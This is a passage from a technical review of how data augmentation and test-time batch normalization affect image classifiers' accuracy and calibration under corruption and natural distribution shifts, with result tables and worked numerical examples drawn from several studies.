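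The second favorable result comes from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. AugMix cut the error from 63.9% to 58.9%, DeepAugment cut it to 57.8%, and the two together cut it to 53.2%. Training on style-transferred images lowered it to 58.5%, but raised the error on ordinary photographs of the same categories from 7.9% to 8.9%.

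Augmentation did much less on the other natural tests in the paper:

- **StreetView StoreFronts** asks for the type of business in a photograph and varies the camera, the year and the country. Augmentation gave no marked improvement.
- **DeepFashion Remixed** asks for the type of clothing and varies its size, the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of the item is hidden. Augmentation gave no marked improvement here either.
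- **ImageNet-A** accuracy rose from 2.2% to only 3.9% with DeepAugment and AugMix together, compared with 11.4% for pretraining on ten times more data.

### How far the two studies disagree

The two groups disagree less about the results than about how to summarize them. Taori and colleagues also tested ImageNet-R and found that DeepAugment with AugMix was 11.2 points above the curve. Their main test sets contained no artistic renditions or photographs chosen for blur, the two cases where Hendrycks and colleagues found clear gains. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that some methods help with changes in texture and local image statistics but not with other changes, such as geography.

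Both sets of results fit the idea that gains carry over when the natural shift changes images in roughly the way the synthetic corruptions or augmentations do. Blurry photographs are the obvious example, and style-transferred training images look somewhat like the paintings in ImageNet-R. But shifting, slanting or posterizing an image doesn't reproduce the differences between pharmacies in different countries.

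A result in Taori and colleagues' appendix fits too. On the YouTube frames, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 points more accurate than the plain network and 5.4 points above the curve. For training on images with Gaussian noise, the figures were 4.0 and 3.6 points. They don't explain this, but online video is usually heavily compressed, so the compressed training images probably resembled the test frames. The same training did not help consistently on the other natural sets.

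This explanation relies partly on judgments of resemblance made after the results were known. Neither group measured the distance between augmentations and natural shifts, as Mintun and colleagues did for augmentations and corruptions. The explanation also doesn't easily account for why AugMix, which imitates no artistic style, helped with paintings and toys. AugMix's tone changes may have made the networks rely less on realistic texture.

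### Which corruptions predict natural robustness best?

If resemblance matters, a benchmark with many similar corruptions will mostly measure robustness to one kind of shift. Laugros and colleagues called ImageNet-C unbalanced for this reason in their first paper on overlap. Eight of its 15 corruptions are overlapping noises, blurs and pixelation. AugMix's improvement was nearly twice as large on these eight as on the other seven, so the benchmark's balance affects how good the method looks.

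In a follow-up, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested whether a better-balanced selection of corruptions predicts natural robustness more closely. They measured the overlap between every pair of 40 corruptions, then grouped those with similar patterns of overlap, which gave six categories. Five are easy to interpret: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts and color distortions. The sixth is a mixture.

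To check the grouping, they tested 21 networks on all 40 corruptions. Across the networks, the correlation between robustness to one corruption and robustness to another averaged 0.67 within a category and 0.10 between categories.

Next, they drew 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs. For each benchmark, they measured how much accuracy each of the 21 networks lost and correlated those losses with the networks' losses on a natural test set. The table gives the average correlations.

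| Natural test set | ImageNet-C (15 corruptions) | 2 categories × 3 corruptions | 6 categories × 1 | 6 categories × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857 | 0.691 | 0.751 | 0.785 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.796 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.748 |

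Laugros and colleagues found that a benchmark of six corruptions from six categories predicted natural robustness better than one of six corruptions from two categories, and on average slightly better than all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Adding more corruptions per category improved the prediction further. When they replaced corruptions so that some categories had many more members than others, the average correlation between a 12-corruption benchmark and natural robustness fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680.

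The advantage over ImageNet-C is modest, and it reverses on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. A difference of 0.05 in average correlation is weak evidence when it comes from only 21 networks, several of them variants of the same design. The finding that variety helps is more convincing because it held on all five natural sets.

These correlations are also much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, who found 0.24 for ImageNetV2 where Laugros and colleagues found 0.857. The two groups tested different networks, but the main reason is probably the way they measured robustness. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy:

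$$R(f, P) = A_{standard}(f) - A_P(f)$$

Here $A_P$ is accuracy on the shifted images $P$. A generally better network tends to lose less accuracy on both corrupted images and ImageNetV2, so the two drops correlate even if corruption robustness adds nothing to what clean accuracy already predicts. Laugros and colleagues say that the networks they compare have similar clean accuracy, but these range from ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt pretrained on extra data. The high correlations are therefore useful for choosing between benchmarks, but they don't refute Taori and colleagues' point that corruption scores add little information once clean accuracy is known.

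### Calibration across hospitals, wildlife cameras and regions

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of mixup and AugMix for calibration under natural shift. Their results on corrupted CIFAR images favored AugMix after temperature scaling. They also used three datasets with natural shifts from the WILDS collection. In Camelyon17, a model detects tumors in tissue images from different hospitals. In iWildCam, it identifies 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras at different sites. In FMoW, it sorts satellite images from different regions and years into 62 kinds of land use. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

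| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Standard | 86.83% | 12.23% | 6.18% |
| | Mixup | 88.33% | 2.62% | 2.05% |
| | AugMix | 70.99% | 16.99% | 8.19% |
| iWildCam | Standard | 77.51% | 14.99% | 3.61% |
| | Mixup | 75.85% | 3.50% | 3.88% |
| | AugMix | 49.07% | 22.18% | 3.36% |
| FMoW | Standard | 52.31% | 41.94% | 5.70% |
| | Mixup | 51.53% | 25.16% | 5.53% |
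| | AugMix | 27.47% | 48.68% | 3.08% |

Before scaling, mixup was far better calibrated than standard training on all three datasets, and AugMix was worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that aggressive augmentation does well on synthetic data but poorly on real data.

The AugMix figures need more cautious interpretation because accuracy also fell, by 16 to 28 points. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so the AugMix network's confidence on iWildCam was at most 71.3%. If the standard network was overconfident throughout, its confidence was about 92.5%. AugMix therefore lowered confidence by at least 21 points, but accuracy fell by 28, and ECE rose by the difference. By the same estimate, confidence fell by at least 11 points on Camelyon17 and 18 on FMoW. The high ECE evidently comes from a failure to classify the images, not from increased confidence.

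It is unclear why AugMix failed to classify them. Zhang and colleagues used its default settings, which may not suit fine-tuning on tissue slides or camera-trap pictures. Posterizing and solarizing could remove color differences that matter in stained tissue, and strong distortions could hide a small animal in a dark scene. The models may also have been poorly trained, since AugMix did unusually badly on Tiny-ImageNet-C in the same paper. A practitioner who saw a 28-point drop in accuracy would normally change the settings or abandon the method, so these results don't show how a well-tuned AugMix would perform.

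After temperature scaling, AugMix had the lowest ECE of the three methods on iWildCam and FMoW. A model that is right 27% of the time is still a poor classifier, even if its confidence matches its accuracy. But the result suggests that most of AugMix's miscalibration on these two datasets was general overconfidence, which a single temperature parameter could correct.

Mixup's accuracy stayed within about two points of standard training, so almost all of its improvement came from lower confidence. On iWildCam and FMoW, temperature scaling gave the standard network about the same ECE as mixup, as it did on corrupted CIFAR images. But on Camelyon17, mixup's ECE after scaling was a third of the standard network's, and its accuracy advantage of 1.5 points is too small to explain the difference.

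Temperature scaling may have been easier on iWildCam than on corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues' method, FGR, classified 63.6% of the validation images correctly but 75.2% of the test images. The validation images, which were used to fit the temperature, therefore seem to have been at least as hard as the test images. On the corruption benchmarks, by contrast, the temperature was fitted on clean images.

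Their results for transformers are another reason not to infer calibration on natural shifts from corruption scores. With standard training, three small transformers had an ECE of 5.5% to 8.4% on CIFAR-10-C, far below DenseNet-121's 23.5%. On Camelyon17, the transformers' ECE was 16.0% to 18.3%, higher than DenseNet-121's 12.2%. Pretraining probably accounts for part of the reversal, because the transformers were pretrained for both tests and DenseNet-121 only for Camelyon17. Even so, choosing a network for a hospital by its calibration on CIFAR-10-C would have meant choosing one that was worse calibrated on Camelyon17.

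### Snow and rain on traffic signs

In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, AugMix cut the corruption error on ImageNet-C's simulated snow from 78 to 69. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, found the opposite on traffic signs in 14 categories. They trained on about 19,600 clear images and tested on snow and rain at five severities.

In the heaviest rain, ordinary training gave 57.9% accuracy with an ECE above 30%, while AugMix gave 29.7% accuracy with an ECE of 54.6%. In the heaviest snow, AugMix was again less accurate than ordinary training, falling to about 55% accuracy with an ECE of 32%. In the rain test, the AugMix network's average confidence was at most 84.3%, while the ordinary network's was probably around 90%. As on the WILDS datasets, calibration got worse because accuracy fell by more than confidence did.

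Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about AugMix. The classifier had only four layers, and the images were 32 pixels wide. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also left out AugMix's consistency loss and trained on the clean and augmented images with the ordinary classification loss. The dataset mixes real and computer-generated signs and applies each type of weather at five set severities, so the shift is not purely natural.

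The methods that did best used a generative network to add realistic weather to the training images. They reached about 76% accuracy with an ECE of about 20% at the highest severity of snow, and the best version reached 70.2% accuracy on the heaviest rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues attribute the advantage to learning realistic variation from data, which handcrafted operations can't imitate. But these methods trained on imitations of the test conditions, so their success is more evidence that training on images similar to the test images helps. It doesn't show how they would handle weather the generator hadn't learned, though that may not matter to a company that knows its cars will drive in snow and rain.

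### When the images look normal

Unlike snow or blur, many natural shifts don't make an image look wrong. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied one such shift by training networks to recognize broad categories, such as "dog", from some subtypes and testing them on others. In the largest dataset, drawn from ImageNet, 25 categories had 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 new ones in the test.

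A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on this dataset classified 91.0% of images of familiar subtypes correctly, with an average confidence of 93.4%. On new subtypes, accuracy fell to 60.7%, but confidence fell only to 82.3%, and ECE rose from 2.5% to 21.7%.

Corruption also makes networks overconfident, so the useful comparison is between shifts that lower accuracy by the same amount. Su and colleagues applied all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the images of familiar subtypes and interpolated between severities. For example, if a blur lowered accuracy by 20 points at severity 2 and 40 points at severity 3, they would estimate the fall in confidence at a 30-point loss as halfway between the falls at those two severities. They averaged these estimates over every corruption that could produce the required loss.

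| Dataset | Accuracy loss (points) | Fall in confidence, corruption | Fall in confidence, new subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | about 30 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living things, 17 categories | about 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Objects, 26 categories | about 39 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist, 25 categories | about 13 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | | 17.3 | 9.9 |

On every dataset, the network's confidence fell much less for new subtypes than for visible damage that caused the same number of extra mistakes. The iNaturalist comparison uses only three corruptions, because most of the others reduced accuracy too much even at their mildest. The comparisons on the other three datasets use 11 to 14 each.

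Corruption benchmarks may therefore understate a network's overconfidence on ordinary-looking images. A method that lowers confidence on visibly damaged images could do well on ImageNet-C without helping on ordinary-looking ones. A method that lowers confidence on every image would help with new subtypes but worsen calibration on familiar ones, where the ImageNet network was already nearly calibrated. Su and colleagues didn't test mixup or AugMix, so this is an inference, though mixup's results on the WILDS datasets are consistent with it.

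Temperature scaling fitted on familiar subtypes only partly corrected the problem, reducing ECE on new subtypes from 21.7% to 17.8% on the ImageNet data and from 19.3% to 8.3% on iNaturalist. The probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one also fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on most of the datasets, and temperature scaling can do little to fix that.

The contrast with corruption was much weaker for pretrained networks. With an ImageNet-pretrained backbone, confidence on new subtypes fell by 14.5 points, compared with 11.2 when training from scratch, for about the same loss of accuracy. That is close to the response to corruption. The calibration gap between familiar and new subtypes narrowed from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Most practitioners start from a pretrained network, so the from-scratch figures probably overstate the difference they would see.

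More varied training images also helped. When Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes from one to four while keeping the number of training images per category fixed, the calibration gap shrank from 31 to 23 points. Taori and colleagues likewise found that larger and more diverse datasets were the only intervention that improved accuracy on several natural shifts, though not every large dataset did so.

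## How does recomputing normalization statistics at test time help under corruption?

Mixup, AugMix and the other augmentation methods change a network's training. Test-time batch normalization instead recomputes a trained network's normalization statistics on the corrupted images, without using their labels. It needs no augmentation, so its gains can't come from training images that resemble the test corruptions.

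### What batch normalization does

Each layer of a convolutional network produces many channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the image. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed keeping these numbers in a standard range, mainly to speed up training. A value $x$ in one channel becomes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

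Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of images. After training, the network uses fixed values estimated from the training set, so that its prediction for one image doesn't depend on which other images are in the batch.

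The stored values work well if the test images resemble the training images. Corruption can shift or stretch a channel's values, and later layers then receive numbers outside the range they were trained on. Suppose that four clean images give one channel the values 3, 9, 11 and 17, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Brightening the images adds 10 to each value. With $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\epsilon$ ignored, the normalized values are:

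| Images and statistics | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, stored | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Brightened, stored | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Brightened, recomputed | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Many networks set negative values to zero at the next step. This would zero two of the four clean values but none of the brightened ones, so the next layer would receive a very different pattern. The brightened images have a mean of 20 and the same standard deviation as the clean ones, so normalizing them with their own statistics removes the shift completely.

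Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, point out that this recovery is exact only if the corruption multiplies a channel's values by one constant and adds another. If the brightened values were capped at 20, they would be 13, 19, 20 and 20. The last two images would be identical in this channel, so no rescaling could separate them.

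### How many test images are enough?

Statistics from a handful of images are unreliable. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore blend the stored training statistics ($\mu_s$, $\sigma_s^2$) with those of $n$ test images ($\mu_t$, $\sigma_t^2$):

$$w = \frac{n}{N+n}, \qquad \bar{\mu} = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2$$

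Here $w$ is the weight of the test images, and the pseudo sample size $N$ is how many images the training statistics count as. With $N = 0$, the network uses only the test statistics, and with a very large $N$, it uses almost only the training statistics. In the brightness example, eight test images and $N = 32$ would give a weight of 0.2 and a mean of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.

The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE) of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

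| Test images used | $N$ | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.7% |
| 1 | 16 | 71.4% |
| 8 | 32 | 65.0% |
| 32 | 64 | 62.2% |
| All 50,000 | 0 | 62.2% |

Even one image helps, probably because each channel has a value at every position in the image, which gives many measurements. But with so little data, the result depends heavily on the prior. With one image and $N = 1$, the mCE was 117.8%, worse than AlexNet's. Schneider and colleagues tuned $N$ on the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C, as the benchmark's rule allows.

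Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, studied the same idea at about the same time, without blending in the training statistics. Their ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 60.28%. Increasing the batch size beyond about 100 images helped little. They also computed the statistics from the first batch of each corrupted test set and reused them for the rest, which worked almost as well. So the statistics can come from other images with the same corruption.

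The ordinary ImageNet-C test treats each image separately, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones. Schneider and colleagues argue that the ordinary test underestimates robustness in many applications, because the same change affects many images, as when a car drives through a sandstorm or a hospital starts using a new scanner. Their own test also helps the method by supplying images already sorted by corruption and severity.

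### Does it add to the gains from augmentation?

Schneider and colleagues also recomputed the statistics of ResNet-50 networks trained with augmentation. The last two columns of the table show how much each method improves on ordinary training.

| Training | mCE, stored | mCE, recomputed | Lead, stored | Lead, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 62.2% | | |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 69.3% | 59.5% | 7.4 | 2.7 |
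| AugMix | 65.3% | 51.0% | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| ANT | 63.4% | 53.6% | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4% | 49.4% | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6% | 45.4% | 23.1 | 16.8 |

AugMix alone improved mCE by 11.4 points, recomputing the statistics alone improved it by 14.5, and the two together improved it by 25.7, almost exactly the sum. The other methods lost more of their lead when the statistics were recomputed, so recomputing seems to provide part of the same benefit as those methods. A network with fewer errors also has less to gain, but this can't fully explain the losses, because AugMix started with fewer errors than Stylized-ImageNet and lost much less of its lead.

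Recomputing normalization statistics improved all 25 standard ImageNet networks that Schneider and colleagues tried, often by about 10 points, but it did not help networks pretrained on billions of images. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used 32 test images to raise ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%, and AugMix's from 48.3% to 56.7%. On CIFAR-10-C, most of their eight networks gained around 10 points. The method requires batch normalization layers, which many vision transformers lack.

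### Which corruptions benefit most?

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested a WideResNet on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with batches of 200 images. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average. The gain was 3.5 points at the lowest severity (from 86.9% to 90.4%) and 23.1 points at the highest (from 56.5% to 79.6%).

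| Family | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 |
| Blur | 14.4 |
| Digital | 7.3 |
| Weather | 4.6 |

Recomputing the statistics slightly reduced accuracy in seven of the 75 cases. All seven were mild versions of brightness, fog, contrast or defocus blur, on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The loss was 0.8 points at the lowest severity of brightness, so the method is least useful on corruptions like this one, even though brightness is the easiest corruption for explaining it. One likely reason for the losses is that statistics from 200 images are less precise than those from a whole training set.

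On ImageNet-C at medium severity, Mehrbod and colleagues found that recomputing the normalization statistics raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 46.0% to 64.1% on contrast and from 46.2% to 64.4% on pixelation. On defocus blur, accuracy fell from 38.0% to 37.2%, perhaps because rescaling can't restore detail that the blur has removed. Their method matches the whole distribution of each channel's values, percentile by percentile, instead of only the mean and variance. Average accuracy was 41.6% without adaptation, 53.1% with recomputing and 54.4% with their method. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from correcting the mean and variance.

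Schneider and colleagues measured how far a corruption moves these two statistics. For a single channel, the squared distance is

$$d^2 = \frac{(\mu_t - \mu_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2} + \left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s} - 1\right)^2$$

In the brightness example, this is $(10/5)^2 + 0 = 4$. Averaged over the network's layers, the distance predicted the error well, and the relationship was nearly linear within a family of corruptions. Since correcting the statistics also removes many of the errors, they conclude that corrupted images often still contain the features a network relies on, but at the wrong level or scale.

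Batch normalization doesn't seem to be what makes networks vulnerable to corruption. Schneider and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-50 without it, and these had mCEs of 72.0% and 72.4%. Those scores are better than the score with batch normalization and stored statistics, but about 10 points worse than the score with recomputed statistics.

### What happens to calibration

Nado and colleagues were especially interested in uncertainty. They found that recomputing the statistics improved an ordinary network's Brier scores and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. It also worked better than temperature scaling with stored statistics.

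The first explanation is that recomputing the normalization statistics brings the network's internal values back into the range it was trained on. One test of this compared the values in the last hidden layer on training images with those on each corrupted test set. The further apart the two distributions were, the worse the Brier score. Recomputing the statistics brought the distributions much closer together, and the Brier scores were more consistently low.

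A return to the familiar range wouldn't guarantee good calibration, because the network could be confidently wrong there too. The second explanation, which is closer to a description, is that the corrupted images end up in parts of this range where the network is less certain. On ImageNet-C, recomputing the statistics slightly lowered confidence and made predictions at a given confidence level more accurate, without making the network underconfident. Nado and colleagues suggest that confidence stays lower than on clean images because the distributions still don't match exactly.

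Confidence fell only slightly, while accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by around 10 points in similar experiments by Schneider et al. and Benz et al. So most of the calibration gain probably comes from higher accuracy, as it did for AugMix on CIFAR-10-C. But the accuracy gain from recomputing statistics doesn't depend on any overlap between augmentations and corruptions.

Lower confidence explains part of the improvement in calibration. On clean ImageNet images, recomputing the statistics slightly reduced accuracy and worsened the Brier score but still improved ECE. If the network was overconfident throughout, its confidence must have fallen by more than its accuracy.

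Nado and colleagues note that dividing by a batch's standard deviation can also act like temperature scaling with a temperature that adapts to each batch. But a final rescaling can't explain the whole effect, because when they recomputed the statistics only in the last normalization layer, the results were noticeably worse than with stored statistics everywhere.

Ensembles were an exception on ImageNet-C. Recomputing the statistics improved their accuracy and Brier score but made their ECE worse. Nado and colleagues attribute the worse ECE to the number of bins used to calculate it. Another possible cause is underconfidence, which Wen and colleagues found in ensembles trained with mixup.

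The calibration benefit doesn't extend to every method that adapts a network at test time. TENT recomputes the statistics and also adjusts each channel's scale and shift to make the network's predictions more confident. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiments, it raised accuracy by 13.3 points, about one point more than recomputing alone. But *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration error tripled as TENT adapted a network to Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C. This is not very surprising, because TENT increases confidence whether or not the predictions are right.

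### Stored statistics and the overlap objection

Augmentation changes both a network's weights and its stored normalization statistics. Mintun and colleagues separated the two effects in an appendix experiment. They took a network trained with only the default augmentation and replaced its stored statistics with those computed on images augmented by each of their 512 schemes. They then tested the network on CIFAR-10-C with its weights unchanged.

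Augmentation schemes that were closer to a corruption, as measured by minimal sample distance (MSD), still tended to give lower error on it. The correlation was strong, though weaker than when the networks trained on the augmentations. So some of the benefit of resemblance doesn't require learning from the augmented images. That part also can't come from memorizing rare examples, which Mintun and colleagues suggested is why a few similar augmentations are enough in ordinary training.

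This fits another result from Schneider and colleagues, who found that corruptions in the same family, except the digital family, mostly shift the statistics in similar ways. They suggest this may be why training on Gaussian noise helped with other kinds of noise in Rusak and colleagues' experiments. A network trained on one kind of noise would already have stored roughly the right statistics for the others.

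If augmentation worked only by changing the stored statistics, recomputing them on the test images should erase its advantage, because an ordinary network would then have suitable statistics too. On ImageNet-C, recomputing them removed nearly two thirds of Stylized-ImageNet's lead and about a third of ANT's, but almost none of AugMix's. AugMix's gain there seems to come mainly from its learned weights. The overlap objection could still apply to it, since weights can also adapt to distortions that resemble the test corruptions.

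## What happens to that help when test images do not arrive as the benchmark supplies them?

The usual test of recomputed normalization statistics favors the method in four ways. Images come in large batches. Every image in a batch has the same corruption at the same severity. All the classes appear about equally often. The corruption changes every region of every image in roughly the same way. Images from a real camera may meet none of these conditions. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) showed that recomputing the statistics can lower accuracy when the last two conditions fail.

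### When some classes are rare or missing

Recomputing treats any change in a channel's mean as an effect of corruption, but the mean also changes when the photographs show different things. Burns and Steinhardt illustrate this with a classifier whose input is a single number. Inputs from class −1 are normally distributed around −2 and those from class +1 around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The classifier picks a class by the input's sign. The two classes are equally common in training, so the overall mean is 0.

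Suppose class −1 makes up 7/8 of the test images and nothing else changes. The mean is now 7/8 × (−2) + 1/8 × 2 = −1.5. Recomputing adds 1.5 to every number, which restores the old mean of 0.

| | Center before | Error before | Center after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class −1 (7/8 of images) | −2 | 2.3% | −0.5 | 30.9% |
| Class +1 (1/8 of images) | 2 | 2.3% | 3.5 | 0.02% |
| All images | | 2.3% | | 27.0% |

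Restoring the old variance as well makes no difference here, because it stretches the numbers away from zero without changing their sign. You also can't tell the kind of change from the mean alone. If a corruption had lowered every number by 1.5, the test mean would again be −1.5, and adding 1.5 would be the right correction.

The same thing happens with real networks. On CIFAR-10-C with all ten classes, recomputing raised accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6%. Accuracy fell as Burns and Steinhardt removed classes from the test images, and it was below 50% with only one class left. The network could still choose any of the ten classes. A single class is an extreme case, but a wildlife camera could easily photograph one species all night.

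The later layers cause most of this damage. When Burns and Steinhardt kept the stored statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 normalization layers, accuracy stayed high even with a single class. Keeping them in the first layers instead didn't help. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colors, which all classes share, while later layers respond to class-specific patterns. The fix takes little work, but people will only use it if they suspect the problem.

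### When only part of the image changes

Each channel has one mean for all positions in the image, so a change at the edges also alters the correction at the center. Burns and Steinhardt give another small example with two positions. The first averages 2 for class −1 and 6 for class +1, and the classifier separates the classes at 4. The second averages 4 for both classes and gives no information about the class.

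If the second position is set to 0 in every image, the channel's mean falls from 4 to 2, and recomputing shifts it back up to 4. Class −1 is then centered on the boundary, so the classifier misclassifies half of it, even though the informative position never changed.

To test this on photographs, they painted a black border over each image that left only the central 25% of its area visible. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.0% with stored statistics and 52.5% with recomputed statistics. On TinyImageNet, recomputing lowered it from 22.6% to 11.8%. The network's internal values for the center were already suitable, but recomputing the statistics rescaled them to compensate for the border.

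No corruption in ImageNet-C blanks out a region of the image, so the benchmark can't reveal this failure. Most of the augmentation methods that Laugros and colleagues tested also failed against painted borders.

### When training images were cropped and test images were not

Recomputing can also correct for a harmless difference. It lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images and from 63.8% to 60.3% on clean TinyImageNet images. Burns and Steinhardt trace this to ordinary data augmentation. Their training images were shifted at random, which left black strips along some edges. The stored statistics include those strips, which the test images lack. Recomputing therefore gives a different mean in some channels and rescales everything, even though the network already handles whole images well.

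Their remedy is to apply the training augmentation to the images used to compute the statistics, but not to the images the network classifies. Accuracy on the clean images then returned to 94.8% and 64.0%. On CIFAR-10-C it rose from 83.6% to 86.7%, but on ImageNet-C it fell from 46.9% to 43.3%. The mismatch this remedy addresses may also help explain why recomputing the statistics slightly hurt performance on the mildest corruptions in Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiments.

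### Natural shifts, and a warning about ECE

Burns and Steinhardt compared stored and recomputed statistics on five test sets, including Stylized ImageNet's repainted photographs and ImageNetV2's newly collected ones.

| Test set | Accuracy, stored | Accuracy, recomputed | ECE, stored | ECE, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% | 21.5% | 11.3% |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7% | 40.1% | 25.0% | 15.2% |
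| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 30.9% | 12.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2% | 60.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% |

Recomputing the statistics helped on the four sets in which an algorithm had changed the texture or style of the images, and hurt on ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs. Burns and Steinhardt compare the method to style transfer. Other researchers had used the same statistics to give one picture the style of another, so matching the test images' statistics to those of the training set should mostly undo changes in style. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in subtler ways that a channel's mean and variance don't capture. If this is right, better estimates of the statistics won't remove the method's weakness on natural shifts. With the training augmentation applied, accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 63.8%, which avoids the loss but is little or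 no gain.

Nado and colleagues also tested ImageNetV2 and reported the Brier score divided by the number of categories. The table shows their scores multiplied by 1,000 to restore the usual scale.

| ResNet-50 | Statistics | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | stored | 62.0% | 0.514 | 0.085 |
| | recomputed | 58.3% | 0.547 | 0.065 |
| Temperature scaling | stored | 62.0% | 0.513 | 0.080 |
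| | recomputed | 58.3% | 0.546 | 0.060 |
| Ensemble | stored | 65.5% | 0.464 | 0.020 |
| | recomputed | 62.1% | 0.502 | 0.026 |

Recomputing the statistics improved the plain network's ECE by about a quarter but worsened its accuracy and Brier score, so someone who compared only ECE would choose the worse predictor. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, which fell 5.7 points, from 70.5% with stored statistics to 64.8% with recomputed ones. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, and ECE improved because it measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. The ensemble had almost no overconfidence to remove, and recomputing made all three of its scores worse.

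A lower ECE that comes from lower confidence is an improvement when nearly every answer is wrong. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Nado and colleagues tested a different network on it, which got fewer than 2% right with either set of statistics. Recomputing the statistics reduced its ECE from 0.407 to 0.290 and its Brier score, where lower is also better, from 1.252 to 1.148. The Brier score distinguishes this result from the one on ImageNetV2, but ECE doesn't.

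### Small batches and mixed corruptions

Small batches do limited harm as long as every image has the same corruption. Guha Majumdar and Saha varied the batch size on six CIFAR-10-C corruptions. With stored statistics, accuracy was 68.5%. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy to 83.6% with 512 images per batch, 83.4% with 128 and 82.3% with 32.

Mixing corruptions is a more basic problem, because a batch has only one mean and one variance per channel. Take a channel whose values on clean images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Suppose brightening adds 10 to the values for half the images in a batch, and darkening subtracts 10 for the other half. The batch's mean is still 10, so recomputing it corrects neither half. The standard deviation rises to about 11, so recomputing it shrinks the differences between images by more than half.

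Even so, Nado and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics gave better calibration than using the stored ones when they mixed up to 19 corruption types, at several severities, in batches of 500. The benefit was smaller than with a single corruption. Some benefit probably remains because many corruptions shift the statistics in similar directions, so an average correction is partly right for most images.

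Results can be much worse with smaller mixed batches. In *MIXNORM*, Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues (2021) tested TENT, which recomputes the statistics and also adjusts some of the network's weights. The table gives TENT's error rates at the highest severity.

| Images per batch | CIFAR-10-C, one corruption | CIFAR-10-C, mixed | ImageNet-C, one corruption | ImageNet-C, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19.7% | 32.7% | 62.7% | 86.1% |
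| 16 | 22.1% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 87.3% |
| 5 | 29.2% | 39.4% | 81.1% | 90.6% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 89.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

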